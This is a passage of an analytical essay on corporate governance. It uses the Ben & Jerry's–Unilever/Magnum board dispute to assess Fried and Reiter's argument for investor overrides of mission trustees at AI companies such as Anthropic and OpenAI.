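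In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and accused its trustees of resisting oversight during an audit. Greenfield quit in September, saying Ben & Jerry's had lost its independence (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed ‘independence’*).

Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, keeping 19.9% of the new company, according to Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. During the spin-off, new bylaws for Ben & Jerry's limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which immediately made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Six of the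 eight directors had left by late January, and the other two had ties to the owner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum had also blocked a new director the independents wanted to appoint.

The merger agreement restricted the removal of directors, but Magnum changed who was eligible to serve, which has the same effect as removal for a director in her tenth year. The defendants call this a lawful application of the governance rules (BakeryandSnacks, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase*). Magnum said the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and promised a new board with an independent majority (VermontBiz, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Mittal has sued separately for defamation, claiming that Unilever threatened to tell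 the public she was leaving over financial misconduct (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*).

The former directors tried to stop Magnum from holding a board meeting without them in April 2026. Judge Kevin Castel refused an emergency order, but said he thought a breach of the merger agreement was likely, according to benjerry1, a newsletter that campaigns against Magnum. On August 21, however, he dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

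Castel's reason was that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's itself to a court order against breaches, but Magnum owned Ben & Jerry's and chose its chief executive. The foundation's lawyers had warned that this reading would leave the owner to enforce the agreement against itself. Unilever had settled in 2022 before a court decided the question, so for years the directors may have bargained with the threat of a lawsuit they had no right to bring. Anthropic's trustees are better protected here because they can sue to enforce their trust agreement themselves.

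The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments that Unilever allegedly missed under the 2022 settlement. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) notes that the dismissed claims concerned the company's political activism, which the independent board was created to protect.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have backgrounds in environmental justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members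 to boost social mission*). They may well take the mission seriously, but under the old rules the independent directors chose their own successors, and those who would have made this choice were no longer on the board.

The brand still campaigns on political issues. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), its spokesperson pointed to recent campaigns on immigration enforcement, voting rights and authoritarianism, including a post criticising the Trump administration over mail-in voting. None of the examples was about Gaza. Cohen still accuses the brand of shying away from criticism, and in October he and Greenfield were discussing a plan to separate it from Magnum and give employees shares. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. The board had five members at the time.

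### The argument for an investor override

Fried and Reiter use the episode to argue about AI companies. They call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a social goal. They count only three companies that have paired such guardians with investors whose interests could sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Self-perpetuating bodies also control Hershey, the chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the drug company, but Fried and Reiter leave these out because the bodies need the companies' profits to pay for their charitable work.

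Critics usually say that guardians do too little because founders, investors and employees with shares pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but nobody can write a similar incentive for benefiting humanity, and guardians who can't be replaced face no consequences for a bad decision. Their decisions may therefore hurt both the investors and the mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in the settlements, but the product is now sold there permanently. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but he returned and most of them lost their seats.

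The paper calls this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk" and presents Anthropic's override clause as a "kill switch" that reduces it. The trustees know that a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss them, so they avoid going too far. Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly dislike what the guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off." Investors in OpenAI have no such power over its Foundation. Fried and Reiter also think Anthropic's trustees are less likely to clash with investors, because the Trust's purposes include stockholders' interests. They think the trustees have less power than OpenAI's directors, too.

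The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes it covers. Its authors concede that the override weakens the trustees' ability to pursue the mission. They don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis so far, or whether society benefits from OpenAI having directors whom investors cannot remove, and they doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon. Their case for the override is therefore much stronger as advice to investors than as advice to the public.

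### Escaping a bad overseer and a good one

Ben & Jerry's is a poor test of a supermajority override because Unilever held all its shares. Under an 85% override, Unilever could have abolished the board on the first day, leaving Cohen and Greenfield with no protection.

It is also not clear that the directors had too much power. Although Unilever had no power to override them, it transferred the trademark rights, changed the chief executive and cut off the foundation, and its successor replaced the board. The directors could embarrass their owner but could not make their decision last. Fried and Reiter concede that they may have misjudged the limits of the directors' power, but reply that the term limits are still being challenged in court and that Unilever treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years while the damage mounted. A right to remove them would have spared Unilever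 much of that damage, but a contract that made clear who could end a licence might have done the same.

The OpenAI evidence has a different weakness. Employees and Microsoft reversed Altman's dismissal in five days, so a stockholder vote could hardly have reversed it much faster. The claim that the directors defeated their own mission also assumes that they acted out of concern for safety. The later review and Murati's testimony cast doubt on that, although the paper counts her among the safety-minded people who left afterwards.

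A larger difficulty is that investors decide whether to use an override based on how much money the overseer costs them, and a good overseer can cost them as much as a bad one. Suppose Anthropic's trustees support delaying a new model, and the delay would cost stockholders $20 billion. Releasing the model now might cause an accident that does $1 trillion in damage, of which stockholders would bear a tenth.

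| | Trustees are right to delay | Trustees are wrong to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident without a delay | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected damage the delay avoids | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Stockholders' share of that damage | $5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Cost of the delay to stockholders | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Stockholders' gain from an override | $15 billion | $19.9 billion |
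| Net effect of an override on everyone | $30 billion loss | $19 billion gain |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Stockholders gain similar amounts from removing the trustees in both cases. If the trustees are right, stockholders would prefer the delay only if they bore more than 40% of the damage.

Fried and Reiter answer that a supermajority is unlikely to oppose trustees strongly when humanity is really at risk, and that investors would also fear public anger or government action. That is plausible when everyone can see the danger. But trustees matter most when the evidence is disputed and a competitor is about to release something similar, and an investor can then sincerely believe the 0.1% figure. Large funds that own shares in most of the economy might hold out, because they would bear more of the damage than a specialist technology investor. With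 a high threshold, fairly few of them could save the trustees.

Deterrence has the same problem as the vote. Trustees who back off because investors are angry will drop a proposal whether or not it is right, and outsiders will see neither the proposal nor its withdrawal. The clause could look harmless for decades because nobody has used it.

Anthropic's structure has also changed since the paper appeared in May 2026. The paper predicted that a stock market listing would dilute the founders and make it harder for them to block an override, but the listing seems to have left them able to block one on their own. This protects the trustees from an investor revolt that the founders do not join, but it also removes much of the accountability to investors that Fried and Reiter praised.

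OpenAI's Foundation is harder for investors to correct, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if it neglects its mission, whatever the share price. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices have the will or the means to use this power well, and Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to loosen the 2025 terms if its structure hurt the price of a listing. A regulator who rarely acts gives investors little protection from a reckless overseer. Still, intervention by the attorneys general is the only one of these checks that could remove a bad overseer without also rewarding investors for removing a good one.

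An override could be made less blunt by having it take effect only after several months, during which the trustees could publish their reasons and a disputed model would stay unreleased. Investors could still remove trustees who had been unreasonable for years, but the override would be nearly useless for escaping a single costly delay. The clause would also have to specify who chooses the replacements. Magnum kept the independent board at Ben & Jerry's but changed the rules on who could sit on it, and the company then picked three new members.
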